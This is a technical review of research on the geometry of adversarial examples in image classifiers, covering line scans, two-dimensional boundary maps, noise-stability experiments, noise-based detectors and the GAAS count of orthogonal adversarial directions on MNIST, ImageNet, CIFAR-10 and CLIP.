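Training on FGSM examples cut the error rate to 17.9%, so the length of the correct stretch depends on training as well as on the image. Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked the retrained network with examples made from the ordinary one, and these caused errors only 19.6% of the time. This suggests that the training did more than make the network's gradient a poor guide to its boundary.

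The radial basis function network's errors had very low confidence because its outputs become weak rather than extreme as a scan moves away from its reference points. The rising confidence in the 2014 plot therefore comes from the near-linear units, and errors can be common without rising confidence.

### Where the line leaves the images

A long stretch of errors matters less if most of its inputs aren't images. The FGSM formula doesn't keep MNIST pixels in their range of 0 to 1. A black pixel that the pattern darkens is outside the range at any positive ε. Once ε exceeds 1, every pixel is outside, as in the last row of the four-pixel example.

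The need to keep digits readable sets an earlier limit on ε. Goodfellow and colleagues defended ε = 0.25 by noting that people read the altered digits easily. They also argued that MNIST digits are practically binary, ink or no ink, so a classifier ought to cope with changes in a range of width 0.5. At ε = 0.5, a perturbation can erase the digit by turning every black and white pixel the same grey. The gradient-sign pattern isn't designed to do that, but the max norm no longer guarantees that a digit remains.

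The L2 norm gives no clear limit either. In *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, a guest lecture at Berkeley, Goodfellow (2016) compared three perturbations with the same L2 length, 3.96. One changed the image's true class, a random one left the class unchanged, and another turned the image into rubbish that belonged to no class. He noted in his slides that 3.96 is small and that attacks typically use 7, the length of an FGSM step of 0.25 on MNIST.

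The 2014 scan therefore bears on pockets only from the boundary to roughly ε = 0.25 or a little beyond. Under the interpretation that survived the continuity argument, a pocket is narrow compared with its distance from the clean image, so this stretch should be compared with the correctly classified stretch before it. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) partly answer the question for a larger set of images in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They moved MNIST test images in steps of 0.05 along directions found by an attack of L2 length 5. The label of a fully connected network first changed at an average distance of 1.64, close to the 2013 distances. If the errors continue to the end of the attack, they fill a stretch of about 3.4, twice the distance to the boundary. But they searched only for the first label change, so they did not measure whether the errors continue beyond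 it.

Tramèr and colleagues ran the same search in two other kinds of direction. The boundary was farther away toward the nearest test image of another class than in the adversarial direction (about 4 for a logistic regression), and farthest toward random inputs. The gradient direction is therefore unusual, and a scan along it can't replace scans in other directions.

### From lines to planes

A scan along a line also can't show how wide the region of errors is. If someone altered the four-pixel classifier to give the correct label everywhere except within 0.001 of the scanned line, the labels in the table would stay the same, but a tiny step to the side would correct almost every error. To distinguish such a thin region from a half-space, the experimenter has to test points off the line.

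David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow did so in a 2016 book chapter, *Adversarial Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, with two-dimensional maps now known as church window plots. *DeepAdversaries*, a later study of galaxy images, describes how they are made. *DeepAdversaries* (2021) gives the adversarial direction as the traditional horizontal axis and a direction perpendicular to it as the vertical axis. Each point of the map stands for the image

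x + u·a + v·b

where a and b are the two directions, each of length 1, and u and v say how far the image moves along them. The colour of the point gives the network's label there, with white for the correct class.

The map would look different under each of the rival views. If a is the gradient direction and the boundary is flat, a vertical line divides the map, with white on the clean image's side and another colour on the other. A thread of errors would appear as a thin horizontal stripe, and scattered pockets would appear as specks on a white background. In his 2016 lecture, Goodfellow showed maps of adversarial cross-sections beside maps of random ones, with the caption "Adversarial examples are not noise". He credited the work to a collaboration with Warde-Farley and Nicolas Papernot.

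The random maps can't distinguish pockets from broad regions. A plane through two random directions captures on average only 2/n of the squared length of the gradient. A flat boundary at distance d from the image therefore meets such a plane at a distance of about d√(n/2), which is 20d for MNIST. For the 2013 distance of about 1.7, this is roughly 34, more than the longest diagonal of the space of MNIST images. A random map would therefore be almost entirely white even if the errors filled a half-space. Weak noise likewise produces no errors, whether they lie in pockets or broad regions.

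The adversarial maps do provide information about thickness. Tramèr and colleagues, including Goodfellow, cite the chapter for the claim that adversarial examples lie in large, contiguous regions and form a space that is "at least two-dimensional". That is one more dimension than the line scan covers, out of 784 for MNIST.

How much the extra dimension shows depends on how researchers choose the second direction. If they pick one because it also raises the loss, they learn only about two special directions. A random perpendicular direction is more informative because it resembles most of the directions that remain. If a large share of those left the error region immediately, a randomly chosen one would probably do so too. *Controlling Over-generalization and its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection* (2018), which tested networks with an additional "dustbin" class for inputs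 that belong to no real class, used four random perpendicular directions for each adversarial one. The adversarial directions came from FGSM or from DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps toward an estimate of the nearest boundary. In the planes shown, the dustbin class had taken over the regions where the ordinary network gave wrong labels, so those regions had visible area in random directions as well. Four directions are a small sample, though. Even if all four stay inside an error region, the result shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than 53% of random directions leave it.

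Distances on such plots are easy to misread. According to *DeepAdversaries*, each axis runs from −1 to 1 on a scale specific to the image, which makes maps of different images hard to compare. The choice of plane also matters, so it is useful that Ford and colleagues print several slices through the same CIFAR-10 test image.

### Photographs and larger networks

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) mapped the surroundings of one ImageNet photograph, an anemone fish, for five networks that sort photographs into a thousand classes: three ResNets of different depths, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. They used the same plane for all five, with the gradient direction of VGG-16 as the horizontal axis and a random perpendicular direction as the vertical axis.

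Each network labelled the fish correctly only in a central area, which was narrower along the gradient than along the random direction. To the right, where the loss rises, wrong labels soon appeared, and all three ResNets predicted "orange" first. The networks also lost the correct label to the left, much sooner than along the random direction, even though moving left should make that label more secure and in a linear model would always do so. Liu and colleagues explain that the gradient changes so much at larger distances that moving left along its original direction no longer favours the correct label.

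The plane contained few of the thousand class labels, from 9 for ResNet-50 to 21 for ResNet-101 and GoogLeNet. A fine mixture of all possible errors would show far more. The count doesn't measure how many separate patches each label forms, so it can't rule out a mixture of the same few labels.

VGG-16's map contained something closer to a pocket, a small hole of wrong labels inside the correct region. Liu and colleagues suggest that such holes may explain why very small perturbations fool the network they were made for but seldom any other. When an optimiser fooled VGG-16 with changes of about 1.6 grey levels out of 255, the other four networks still labelled 84% to 94% of the images correctly. The 2013 lengthening test suggests another explanation, that the other networks' boundaries are a little farther out. Lengthening the VGG-16 perturbations would help to distinguish the two explanations,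 because an image in a hole should regain its correct label on VGG-16 as its perturbation grows. A hole in a two-dimensional map also need not be an isolated region, because the errors in it may join the others through a dimension outside the map.

A line scan in the same paper departs more clearly from the 2014 account. Liu and colleagues moved another photograph along VGG-16's gradient and recorded whether ResNet-152 labelled it correctly. The label became wrong after a small step, then correct, wrong, correct again, and finally wrong. This sequence has three wrong stretches, although the paper counts four. They therefore looked for the shortest successful step by trying every multiple of 0.1 in turn, because a binary search, which halves the remaining distance at each try, is reliable only if the label changes once.

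This scan is a counterexample to the idea that errors, once reached, continue without a break. The label changed only a handful of times, so the scan doesn't show fine pockets. The direction came from another network, whose gradients are nearly perpendicular to ResNet-152's, with an average cosine of 0.02. Goodfellow and colleagues had claimed long stretches of error along a network's own gradient-sign direction. The interrupted scan doesn't contradict their result, but it limits how far that result extends to directions taken from other networks.

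Liu and colleagues ran a broader check on 100 photographs, taking a single step along each network's own gradient. An optimiser found errors for every photograph on every network, with average changes of 1.2 to 1.6 grey levels. The single steps, clipped to valid pixel values, changed the images by about 23 grey levels on average, 15 to 19 times as far. If the boundaries were flat, almost every step would end in an error. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet each still labelled 1% of the images correctly, and the ResNets 4% or 5%. On those images the line either missed the nearby errors or passed through them and out again, and clipping may have bent some of the paths. With gradient-sign steps of similar size, the share of correct labels ranged from 0% for VGG-16 to 13% for ResNet-101.

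Most photographs, then, are still misclassified when the step is many times longer than necessary. The size of the change alone can't explain this, since Gaussian noise with the same average change caused errors on only 14% to 33% of the noisy images. But the test again checks only one point on each photograph's line, so a stretch of errors interrupted by correct classifications, like the one on ResNet-152, would still count as a success if the step ended at an error.

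Long stretches of one wrong label can occur even where the class scores are far from linear. Jetley and Lord (2018) tracked the class scores of a CIFAR-10 network along lines extending far to both sides of an image. The seven labels printed along one scan are frog, frog, bird, bird, bird, frog, frog. On another, the label changes from ship to frog and then to bird in both directions. Linear scores could not produce either order, because a class that lost the highest score along a line could not regain it.

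## Does an adversarial image stay adversarial when noise is added?

Line scans don't measure how thick the error regions are in other directions. Random noise tests all of those directions at once. Researchers add noise as large as the original perturbation to an image that already fools the network, then check whether the network still assigns the wrong label.

### Early attempts to wash out the perturbation

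Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tried to use noise to undo adversarial attacks. They assumed at first that a network's "blind-spots" were small and localised, so random noise would move an image out of them. They attacked four MNIST networks and caused errors on 99.6% to 100% of the images, with average changes of 0.084 to 0.098 per pixel. They then added Gaussian noise, either to the image alone or to the image and all hidden layers, and averaged each network's predictions over 20 noisy runs.

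Adding noise mostly failed to repair the adversarial images. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, about the size of the attack, restored the correct classification of a little over 35% of the convolutional network's adversarial images when added to every layer, and it lowered accuracy on clean images by about three percentage points. Gu and Rigazio concluded that the blind spots are "relatively large" in volume and "locally continuous". The 35% is hard to interpret geometrically, though, because noise in the hidden layers changes the network's calculation without moving the image.

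Other treatments worked much better. Blurring with a 5-pixel kernel cut the smallest network's error rate on adversarial images from 99.9% to 43.5%, but raised its error rate on clean images from 1.8% to 2.6%. An autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce images) trained to turn adversarial images back into their originals reduced the adversarial error rate to between 2.2% and 9.2%, even on images made to fool a different network from the one its training images targeted. Another autoencoder, trained only to remove Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, reduced it to between 4.9% and 11.5%.

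The success of blurring and denoising is consistent with large adversarial regions. Both methods move an image roughly back toward the original, and the boundary is close in that direction even if the errors fill a half-space. Noise has no preferred direction, so it is the better test of how thick the regions are.

The attack itself probably made the images more resistant to noise. Szegedy and colleagues had chosen the balance between perturbation length and loss separately for each image. To save time, Gu and Rigazio used one setting for all the images of a network, strong enough to fool it on 99% of them. Images on which the network was easy to fool would have ended up well past the boundary. On a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the average change was 0.084, compared with 0.058 for the 2013 network of the same layout, although differences in training may explain some of the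 gap.

### 375 adversarial images under noise

In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015), Tabacof and Valle designed an experiment to test whether adversarial images are isolated. They used three classifiers. Two classified MNIST digits. One was a logistic regression, which is linear and mislabels about 7.5% of digits, and the other was a convolutional network, which mislabels 0.8%. The third was OverFeat, a large convolutional network for ImageNet photographs. Its inputs have 146,523 values (221 × 221 pixels in three colours), compared with 784 for a digit.

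Tabacof and Valle made 125 adversarial images for each classifier. For MNIST, they drew 125 correctly labelled test digits at random and chose a random wrong label for each. For ImageNet, they took five photographs from each of five classes and attacked each photograph with five target labels. Their optimiser balanced the length of the distortion against the loss, and a bisection search found the lowest weight on the loss that still produced the target label. Like the 2013 search, this one tends to stop just past the decision boundary.

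The researchers then added Gaussian noise to every adversarial image and its clean original, drawing 100 random patterns for each image at each noise strength. They recorded whether the classifier gave the original label, the adversarial label or some other one. The variance of the noise ranged from 1/32 to 32 times that of the adversarial distortion's pixel values, so its length ranged from about 0.18 to 5.7 times that of the distortion.

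The adversarial images were not isolated. Noise had to be considerably stronger than the distortion that had produced them to move them completely out of the adversarial region, especially for OverFeat. The clean images were much more stable than the adversarial ones. Some images lost their label under weak noise, while others kept it at every noise level tested. In almost every OverFeat experiment with noise as strong as the distortion, either all 100 noisy copies kept the starting label or all of them lost it. The MNIST results varied more gradually.

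The paper's average distortion for an OverFeat pixel, given as 118.4 on a scale from 0 to 255 with a standard deviation of 1.9, can't be taken at face value. A change of 118 grey levels would be obvious, yet the printed adversarial photographs look the same as the originals. The 118.4 is probably the average brightness of the dataset. Felix (2015), in *How to do normalization on pretrained imagenet models?*, a question on a forum for Torch users, quotes code that prepares images for OverFeat by subtracting 118.380948 from every pixel value and dividing by 61.896913. If Tabacof and Valle reversed both steps when they converted distortions back to grey levels, they would have added the dataset's average to every distortion.

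The MNIST values fit this explanation, since the paper's average distortions of 30.7 and 27.5 are close to the dataset's mean brightness of about 33. Tabacof and Valle also say that keeping noisy pixels within the valid range had little effect on the noise, which could not be true if the noise had raised every pixel by 118. Adding a constant doesn't change a standard deviation, so the reported standard deviations of 1.9 for OverFeat, 18.3 for the logistic regression and 23.0 for the MNIST network are probably right. They correspond to 0.007, 0.07 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

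### How dimension affects stability

OverFeat's adversarial images could be more stable than the MNIST ones even if the error regions had exactly the same shape. Suppose that the boundary is flat and that an adversarial image lies beyond it by a fraction a of the distortion's length L. Noise of the same length has a standard deviation of L/√n in any single direction, including the direction back to the boundary. If the noise variance is λ times that of the distortion, the earlier flat-boundary calculation gives

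P(still adversarial) = Φ(a√n / √λ)

The effect of the noise depends heavily on the number of pixel values, n, because the noise strength is fixed by its total length. Noise as long as the distortion pushes an image toward the boundary by only about 1/383 of that length when n is 146,523, compared with 1/28 when n is 784.

| Distance past the boundary, as a share of the distortion | MNIST, equal variance | OverFeat, equal variance | MNIST, 32 times the variance | OverFeat, 32 times the variance |
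|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 1% | 0.61 | Above 0.999 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 0.92 | Practically 1 | 0.60 | Above 0.999 |

An optimiser that overshoots the boundary by 1% therefore produces an adversarial digit that is fragile under noise and an adversarial photograph that is very stable under it. The 1% is only an illustration, because Tabacof and Valle did not report the overshoot. But high dimension alone can produce much of the stability they found for OverFeat.

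Overshooting a flat boundary can also produce part of the all-or-nothing pattern. With such a boundary, an image gives mixed results, meaning that between 5% and 95% of its noisy copies keep the wrong label, only if the overshoot is below about 0.4% of the distortion for OverFeat, or 6% for MNIST. If overshoots are typically a few percent, most photographs will keep the wrong label in every copy and many digits will give mixed results.

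Distance from the boundary can also explain why clean images are more stable. If the distortion moves an image 1% farther than needed to reach the boundary, the clean image is 100 times as far from the boundary as its adversarial version. Even at 32 times the variance, noise would move a digit across a flat boundary at that distance less than once in a million draws.

The logistic regression is a useful check because the shape of its regions is known. Each label has the highest score in an intersection of at most nine half-spaces, so the adversarial images lie in large regions with flat sides. Yet Tabacof and Valle found that weak noise returned more adversarial images to the correct label for the logistic regression than for the convolutional network. A return to the correct label under weak noise is therefore poor evidence that adversarial images lie in thin pockets. Under strong noise,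 more of the logistic regression's images than the network's stayed adversarial, and their share levelled off. A linear classifier should behave this way, because once the noise is much larger than the image, the label depends only on the noise's direction. Each of the ten labels has the highest score for a fixed share of directions, on average a tenth.

A single flat boundary cannot explain why all the noisy copies would lose the adversarial label, because at least half of them stay on the adversarial side however strong the noise is. If all the copies lose the label, other boundaries must be close or the boundary must curve around the adversarial region. In high dimensions, very little curvature is enough. With an overshoot of 1% and noise as long as the distortion, about 95% of the copies leave the region if the boundary curves around it with an average radius of 35 times the distortion's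 length. An OverFeat image that lost the adversarial label in all 100 copies could therefore lie just inside a region with nearly flat sides.

### How thin a region can noise detect?

A test with random noise can easily fail to detect that an error region is thin in one direction. If the region is a flat sheet with the adversarial image halfway through its thickness, noise moves the image out only when the noise's component perpendicular to the sheet exceeds half the thickness. With noise as long as the distortion, 95% of the noisy copies stay inside a sheet whose thickness is 14% of the distortion's length for MNIST, or only 1% for OverFeat. The OverFeat image would therefore look very stable, although a perpendicular step of half a percent of the distortion's length would correct the error.

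Thinness in many directions is much easier to detect. If a region is as thin as that OverFeat sheet in 100 perpendicular directions, the probability that a noisy copy stays inside it falls from 95% to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Practically every copy would fall outside a ball-shaped pocket whose radius is clearly smaller than the distortion. So if adversarial images survive noise of the same length as the distortion, their regions can't be narrow in most directions, though they could still be very thin in a few.

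A second run of the OverFeat experiment suggests that the network's decision boundaries are not flat on the scale of the noise. Because the distortions contain more extreme pixel changes than Gaussian noise does, Tabacof and Valle drew each pixel's change from the distribution of the distortion's own pixel changes. The resulting heavy-tailed noise had the same variance as the distortion but not its spatial pattern. OverFeat's images changed labels more often under this noise than under Gaussian noise of equal variance, while the MNIST classifiers responded similarly to both.

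If the boundary is flat, the two kinds of noise should have practically the same effect, because the effect depends on a weighted sum of the changes to all 146,523 pixel values. Such a sum is close to normally distributed even if the individual changes are not, unless a few pixels have most of the weight. So if the variances matched, the difference must come from bends in the boundary or from other boundaries nearby. A network's first layers respond to small patches of pixels, so a few extreme changes could affect them more than many moderate ones, though the experiment didn't test this.

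### Votes among noisy copies

Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, found adversarial images much less stable than clean ones. They took an MNIST image of a 0 and made adversarial versions for each of the nine wrong labels, using three variants of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to search for the smallest successful perturbation. Around each adversarial image, they sampled 10,000 points from a box that let every pixel change by up to 0.3 within the valid range. For most of the adversarial images, the network labelled the majority of these points 0, the correct answer. It also labelled almost all the points sampled around the clean image 0.

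They turned this into a defence that labels an image by a majority vote among 1,000 points in a box around it. They chose the largest box that did not reduce accuracy on clean validation images, which was ±0.3 for MNIST and ±0.02 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean test images stayed at 99.4% and 90.1%. The vote reduced the rate at which the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack produced its target label from 100% to 0.2% on MNIST and 2.6% on CIFAR-10.

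Noise with no preferred direction could not cause this result if the boundary were flat. But the box around a digit stops at black and white, so a black pixel can only get brighter, by 0.15 on average, and a white one can only get darker. All the samples shift toward grey, and that shared direction may account for part of the result.

Curvature is the other likely cause, and one of Cao and Gong's attacks allows a rough estimate of it. The attack lengthened the L2 perturbations to move the images farther past the boundary. With 25% more length, half of the MNIST attacks succeeded against the vote. The average perturbation was about 2.0 long, so the extra length put the images about 0.5 past the boundary. If the boundary were flat, about 99.8% of the box's points would then be on the adversarial side. For half of the attacks to fail anyway, the boundary would typically have to bend about 0.5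 into the adversarial side at the edge of the sampled area, about 4.9 away. That corresponds to a radius of curvature of about 24, not much less than the longest diagonal of the MNIST input space.

Paiton and colleagues found that, on average, the decision boundary curves away from the clean image and around the error region. This curvature makes an adversarial image near the boundary easier to correct by adding noise. The error region is narrower than a half-space but far wider than a small pocket.

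Other images on the same networks stayed adversarial under the vote. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a confidence setting, k, that makes it continue until the target label's score leads by a chosen margin. On MNIST, with k at about 20, every attack succeeded against the vote, and the perturbations were 70% longer on average than the minimal ones. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations had to be twice the minimal length for every attack to succeed. Some of the stronger perturbations made the digits hard for people to recognise, so not all of these images still count as adversarial examples.

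Simply lengthening the perturbations was less reliable. On MNIST, the success rate peaked at 64% when the perturbations were twice their original length, then fell because further lengthening moved images into the regions of other labels. An image can leave the region of one wrong label and still be misclassified, so success rates for a chosen label understate how far errors extend.

### Where the attack stops

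Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, compared attacks that stop at different places. They attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet network, printed the adversarial images, photographed the printouts with a phone and ran the network on the photos. They defined the destruction rate as the share of successful adversarial images that regain the correct label after such a transformation.

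The experiment used three attacks. The fast method is a single FGSM step of ε grey levels. The basic iterative method takes many steps of one grey level and keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. The least-likely-class method takes the same small steps, but toward the label to which the network gave the lowest probability for the clean image. The table gives their destruction rates for randomly chosen photographs.

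| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast method | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely-class method | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |

For the fast method, printing and photographing corrected 61.1% of the images when the attack stopped after a step of 2 grey levels, and only 12.5% when it stopped after a step of 16. These percentages cover only the images that the attack had changed from correct to wrong, out of 102 photographs in each experiment. With so few images, differences of a few points mean little, but a drop this large is unlikely to be chance.

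The size of the allowed change can't explain the differences between attacks. At ε = 16, all three had the same limit per pixel, yet photographing the images corrected the classification of 12.5% of the fast ones and 72.2% of the least-likely-class ones. The fast method uses the full limit on nearly every pixel, so its perturbations are at least as long as those of the other methods, and often longer. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods also find subtler patterns of interdependent pixel values that are easily disturbed. Geometrically, many small steps can follow a narrow part of the error region that a single large step would miss.

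These patterns were easily destroyed even when the network was highly confident in the wrong label. In a second experiment, the group used only images that the network had labelled correctly before the attack and mislabelled after it with a probability of at least 0.8. At ε = 16, the destruction rate fell to 5.1% for the fast method but rose to 60.0% for the basic iterative method and 87.5% for the least-likely-class method. The wrong label's lead in probability over the other labels is therefore a poor measure of how far an image is from the decision boundary.

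A camera also blurs, distorts and recolours an image, so the group tested simpler transformations on 1,000 images with ε = 16. Changing brightness or contrast corrected fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative images and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, Gaussian noise and JPEG compression had stronger effects, correcting up to 80–90% of the images from the iterative methods, while the fast images were again corrected least often. None of the transformations corrected every image.

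### Noise that changes the scores but not the label

Comparing clean and adversarial images is fairer when both are about equally far from a boundary. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, made such a comparison on CIFAR-10 using the multi-step attack PGD, which could change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels. The line from a clean image to its adversarial version crossed the boundary 43% of the way along, on average. The adversarial images were slightly deeper inside their regions than the clean images were, with an average distance to the nearest boundary of 0.37, compared with 0.27 for clean images.

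At this depth, noise usually did not restore the label. The probability of the correct class rose faster than that of any other class, but it never became the highest. This agrees with the flat-boundary calculation. A PGD perturbation of this size has an L2 norm of at most 1.74, and noise with that norm has a standard deviation of 0.031 in any single direction, so a boundary at a distance of 0.37 is about 12 standard deviations away.

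Adding noise to an adversarial image systematically shifted the network's class scores toward the correct class, while adding noise to a clean image caused no such consistent shift. Roth and colleagues used this difference to build a detector. For one CIFAR-10 network, it flagged 99.1% of the adversarial images and 0.2% of the clean ones.

They called the area around these images an "adversarial cone". They mapped the network's average probability for the correct class on planes containing the adversarial direction and a random perpendicular direction. The probability rose on both sides of the adversarial image, as if the correct class surrounded it.

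A wide cone can still contain only a tiny fraction of all directions. Suppose the cone's tip lies where the attack crosses the boundary, 43% of the way along the perturbation. To contain noise that is added to the adversarial image and is as long as the perturbation, the cone has to open at about 60 degrees from its axis, compared with 90 degrees for a half-space. In 3,072 dimensions, a 60-degree cone contains fewer than one in 10¹⁹⁰ of all directions. Noise added to the clean image would never land in it, but an adversarial image well inside it would keep its label under strong noise.

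The shift in the scores depends partly on the attack. When Roth and colleagues optimised perturbations over 100 noisy copies at once, detection on the same network fell to 71.4%, with false alarms on 4.5% of clean images. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that other researchers later exposed flaws in the test by using PGD with an objective designed for that test. *Feedback Learning for Improving the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that He and colleagues developed an attack called OptMargin that evades Cao and Gong's vote. Attackers who look for adversarial images that withstand noise can therefore often find them, so the fragility of ordinary ones doesn't mean that all error regions are thin.

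### Repeats on CLIP in 2025 and 2026

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, studied the effect of noise on CLIP, a model that classifies an image by matching it with short text descriptions. They added uniform noise to clean images and to images attacked with PGD, then measured how far it moved each image's embedding, the list of numbers by which CLIP represents the image. Noise of up to 1 or 4 grey levels per pixel moved the embeddings of adversarial images less than those of clean ones, an effect they call "false stability". Stronger noise moved the adversarial images' embeddings disproportionately far.

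Xing and colleagues note that Wu and colleagues had earlier found that adversarial images are more sensitive to small noise than clean images are. The difference may come from training, since Wu and colleagues built their defence for models trained on adversarial examples.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, found the same reversal on eight datasets of closely related classes, using uniform noise, Gaussian noise, and changes in colour and geometry. The reversal appeared for attacks of 1, 4 and 8 grey levels, but the gap between clean and adversarial images mostly disappeared in CLIP models trained on adversarial examples.

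The labels in the same study are better evidence of thickness than the movement of the embedding, because whether a movement changes the label depends on how close the image is to a boundary. Uniform noise of up to 4 grey levels gave no effective protection against attacks of up to 4 grey levels. With noise of up to 48 grey levels, the average of CLIP's accuracy on clean and on attacked images was 63.0%. Since its accuracy on clean images was at most 100%, it must have labelled at least 26% of the attacked images correctly.

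The stronger noise was at least seven times as long as the attack, so the result resembles what Tabacof and Valle found on OverFeat a decade earlier. If the attack had gone well past the boundary, a flat boundary would not explain this recovery. CLIP's usual input has 150,528 values (224 × 224 pixels in three colours), so random noise has only a small part of its length in any one direction. If half of a full-length attack lay beyond a flat boundary, even the stronger noise would have to deviate by 28 standard deviations to bring the image back across it. The recovered images must therefore have been very close to the boundary, or the boundary curves around their regions at distances several times the length of the attack.

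## How many independent adversarial directions does one image have?

An adversarial image that keeps its wrong label under strong noise can't lie in a region that is thin in most directions. But testing with noise doesn't show how many independent directions lead from the clean image into error. Two-dimensional slices had suggested at least two. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues raised the number to about 25, describing adversarial examples in their abstract as a "contiguous subspace" of that many dimensions.

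"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" counts only orthogonal (perpendicular) directions. Otherwise, an attacker could repeatedly tilt one successful perturbation slightly and count each version as new. The paper's method, GAAS, finds many orthogonal directions at once, but the number it finds depends on both the network and how long the perturbations may be.

### Sharing out the gradient

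Let g be the gradient of the loss at a clean image. A small perturbation r raises the loss by about g·r. Suppose the label changes once the loss has risen by γ. GAAS looks for as many orthogonal perturbations as possible that each raise the loss by at least γ and have an L2 length of at most ε.

A short lemma gives the maximum. Let u be the vector of length 1 that points along the gradient, and let v₁, …, vₖ be orthogonal vectors of length 1. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared components of u along these vectors add up to no more than the squared length of u:

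(u·v₁)² + … + (u·vₖ)² ≤ 1

If each of the k components is at least α, their squares sum to at least kα². That sum can't exceed 1, so k is at most 1/α². k also can't exceed the number of pixel values.

A simple construction reaches this maximum. The sum of k orthogonal unit vectors has length √k, and each vector has a component of 1/√k along that sum. If we rotate the whole set until the sum points along the gradient, we get k orthogonal directions that are equally aligned with the gradient. In three dimensions, they are like the three edges that meet at the corner of a cube, with the gradient along the cube's diagonal. Each edge is 55 degrees from the diagonal. With 25 directions the angle is 78 degrees, and with 44 it is 81, so each perturbation moves the image mostly perpendicular to the gradient.

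To apply the lemma, we need the value of α that makes a perturbation succeed. A perturbation of length ε in direction v raises the loss by about ε‖g‖(u·v). This is at least γ if the component u·v is at least

α = γ / (ε‖g‖)

and the maximum number of orthogonal directions is therefore (ε‖g‖/γ)², rounded down.

Tramèr and colleagues print the reciprocal, α = ε‖g‖/γ. That can't be right, because α would exceed 1 whenever the budget is more than enough for a plain gradient step to succeed. In their informal summary, they also say that the number of directions rises in proportion to γ and falls as ε grows, but it falls with the square of γ and rises with the square of ε. They also say that the number falls as the loss becomes smoother, which is correct if "smooth" means that the gradient is small. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up by most of the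 same researchers, gives the relation correctly.

The misprint probably had no effect on the results. Because the researchers didn't know γ in advance, they tried several values for each image and kept the set with the most misclassified perturbations. They used the linear approximation only to generate candidates, then ran the network on each one to see whether it caused a misclassification.

### Counts for digits and malware

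The main experiment used two pairs of MNIST networks and perturbations of L2 length up to 5. In each pair, the researchers built the directions on a source network and tested them on a target network. They also drew random perturbations of length 5 from the span of the directions (all their weighted sums).

| Networks | Directions that fool the source | Directions that also fool the target | Random draws that fool the source | Random draws that fool the target |
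|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The "25" in "25-dimensional" is thus the average number of directions that fooled both fully connected networks. The number varied widely between images, and the most vulnerable had over 200 directions that fooled the source network. It also varied with the type of network, and the same method found only about two shared directions for the convolutional pair.

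GAAS found far more directions than the other methods tried on the fully connected networks. One of these used the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient to find the best perturbation, then looked for the best one perpendicular to it. It found exactly one direction per image. Another searched only the area around the image where the network is exactly linear. It found an adversarial example for 93% of the images and an average of 2.58 directions, with a maximum of 47. Few of these directions transferred, and for 70% of the images none did.

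Much of the difference comes from how each search chooses its directions. If the boundary is flat, the best first perturbation follows the gradient straight toward it. Every direction perpendicular to that perturbation runs parallel to the boundary, so a search that starts there finds no others. GAAS finds more because it gives each of its perpendicular directions an equal component along the gradient. The two searches can therefore count one direction and forty for the same flat boundary.

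For malware, the researchers used DREBIN, a set of Android programs, and reduced each program to 1,000 yes-or-no features. They ranked the features by their influence on the classifier and divided them into groups of at most 10 with similar total influence. Changing one group at a time gives perturbations that share no features and are therefore orthogonal. For 89% of the programs, at least one group fooled the source network. On average, 42 groups did so, and 22 of them also fooled the target. Changing 10 random features caused no more errors than the networks made on unchanged programs, so the choice of features mattered. The researchers did not check whether the altered programs still worked, so some of the 42 may not be usable attacks.

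### How far apart are two models' boundaries?

A direction that fools two models must cross both of their decision boundaries. Tramèr and colleagues measured the distance between such boundaries with a line search. The same method had found that a fully connected network's boundary was an average distance of 1.64 away in the adversarial direction. They compared that network with two linear classifiers, a logistic regression and a support vector machine, by moving toward adversarial examples, toward images of other classes, and toward random inputs.

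For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the image in all three kinds of direction. In the adversarial direction, the boundaries of two fully connected networks were only 0.32 apart on average, or 0.63 when the second network had been trained on adversarial examples. On an average image, an attack of length 5 crosses both boundaries. Boundaries were much farther apart in the adversarial direction when the support vector machine was the source, perhaps because it treats each digit as a separate two-class problem.

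These distances help explain why a single gradient step transferred more reliably than individual GAAS directions. GAAS increases the number of directions until each one only just crosses the source model's boundary, so many of them can fail to cross the target model's boundary if it is slightly farther out. In the convolutional pair, 68% of single gradient steps transferred, but only 15% of GAAS directions did.

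The number of dimensions can't explain transfer by itself. The group argued that adversarial subspaces with more dimensions are more likely to intersect. But in a 784-dimensional space, two random subspaces through the same image normally share a direction only if their dimensions add up to more than 784, so two with 44 dimensions each would almost never share one. The 25 shared directions must come from a similarity between the networks, such as decision boundaries that lie close together. That similarity may be weaker for photographs, where Liu and colleagues found that different networks' gradients were almost perpendicular.

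### What the number 25 measures

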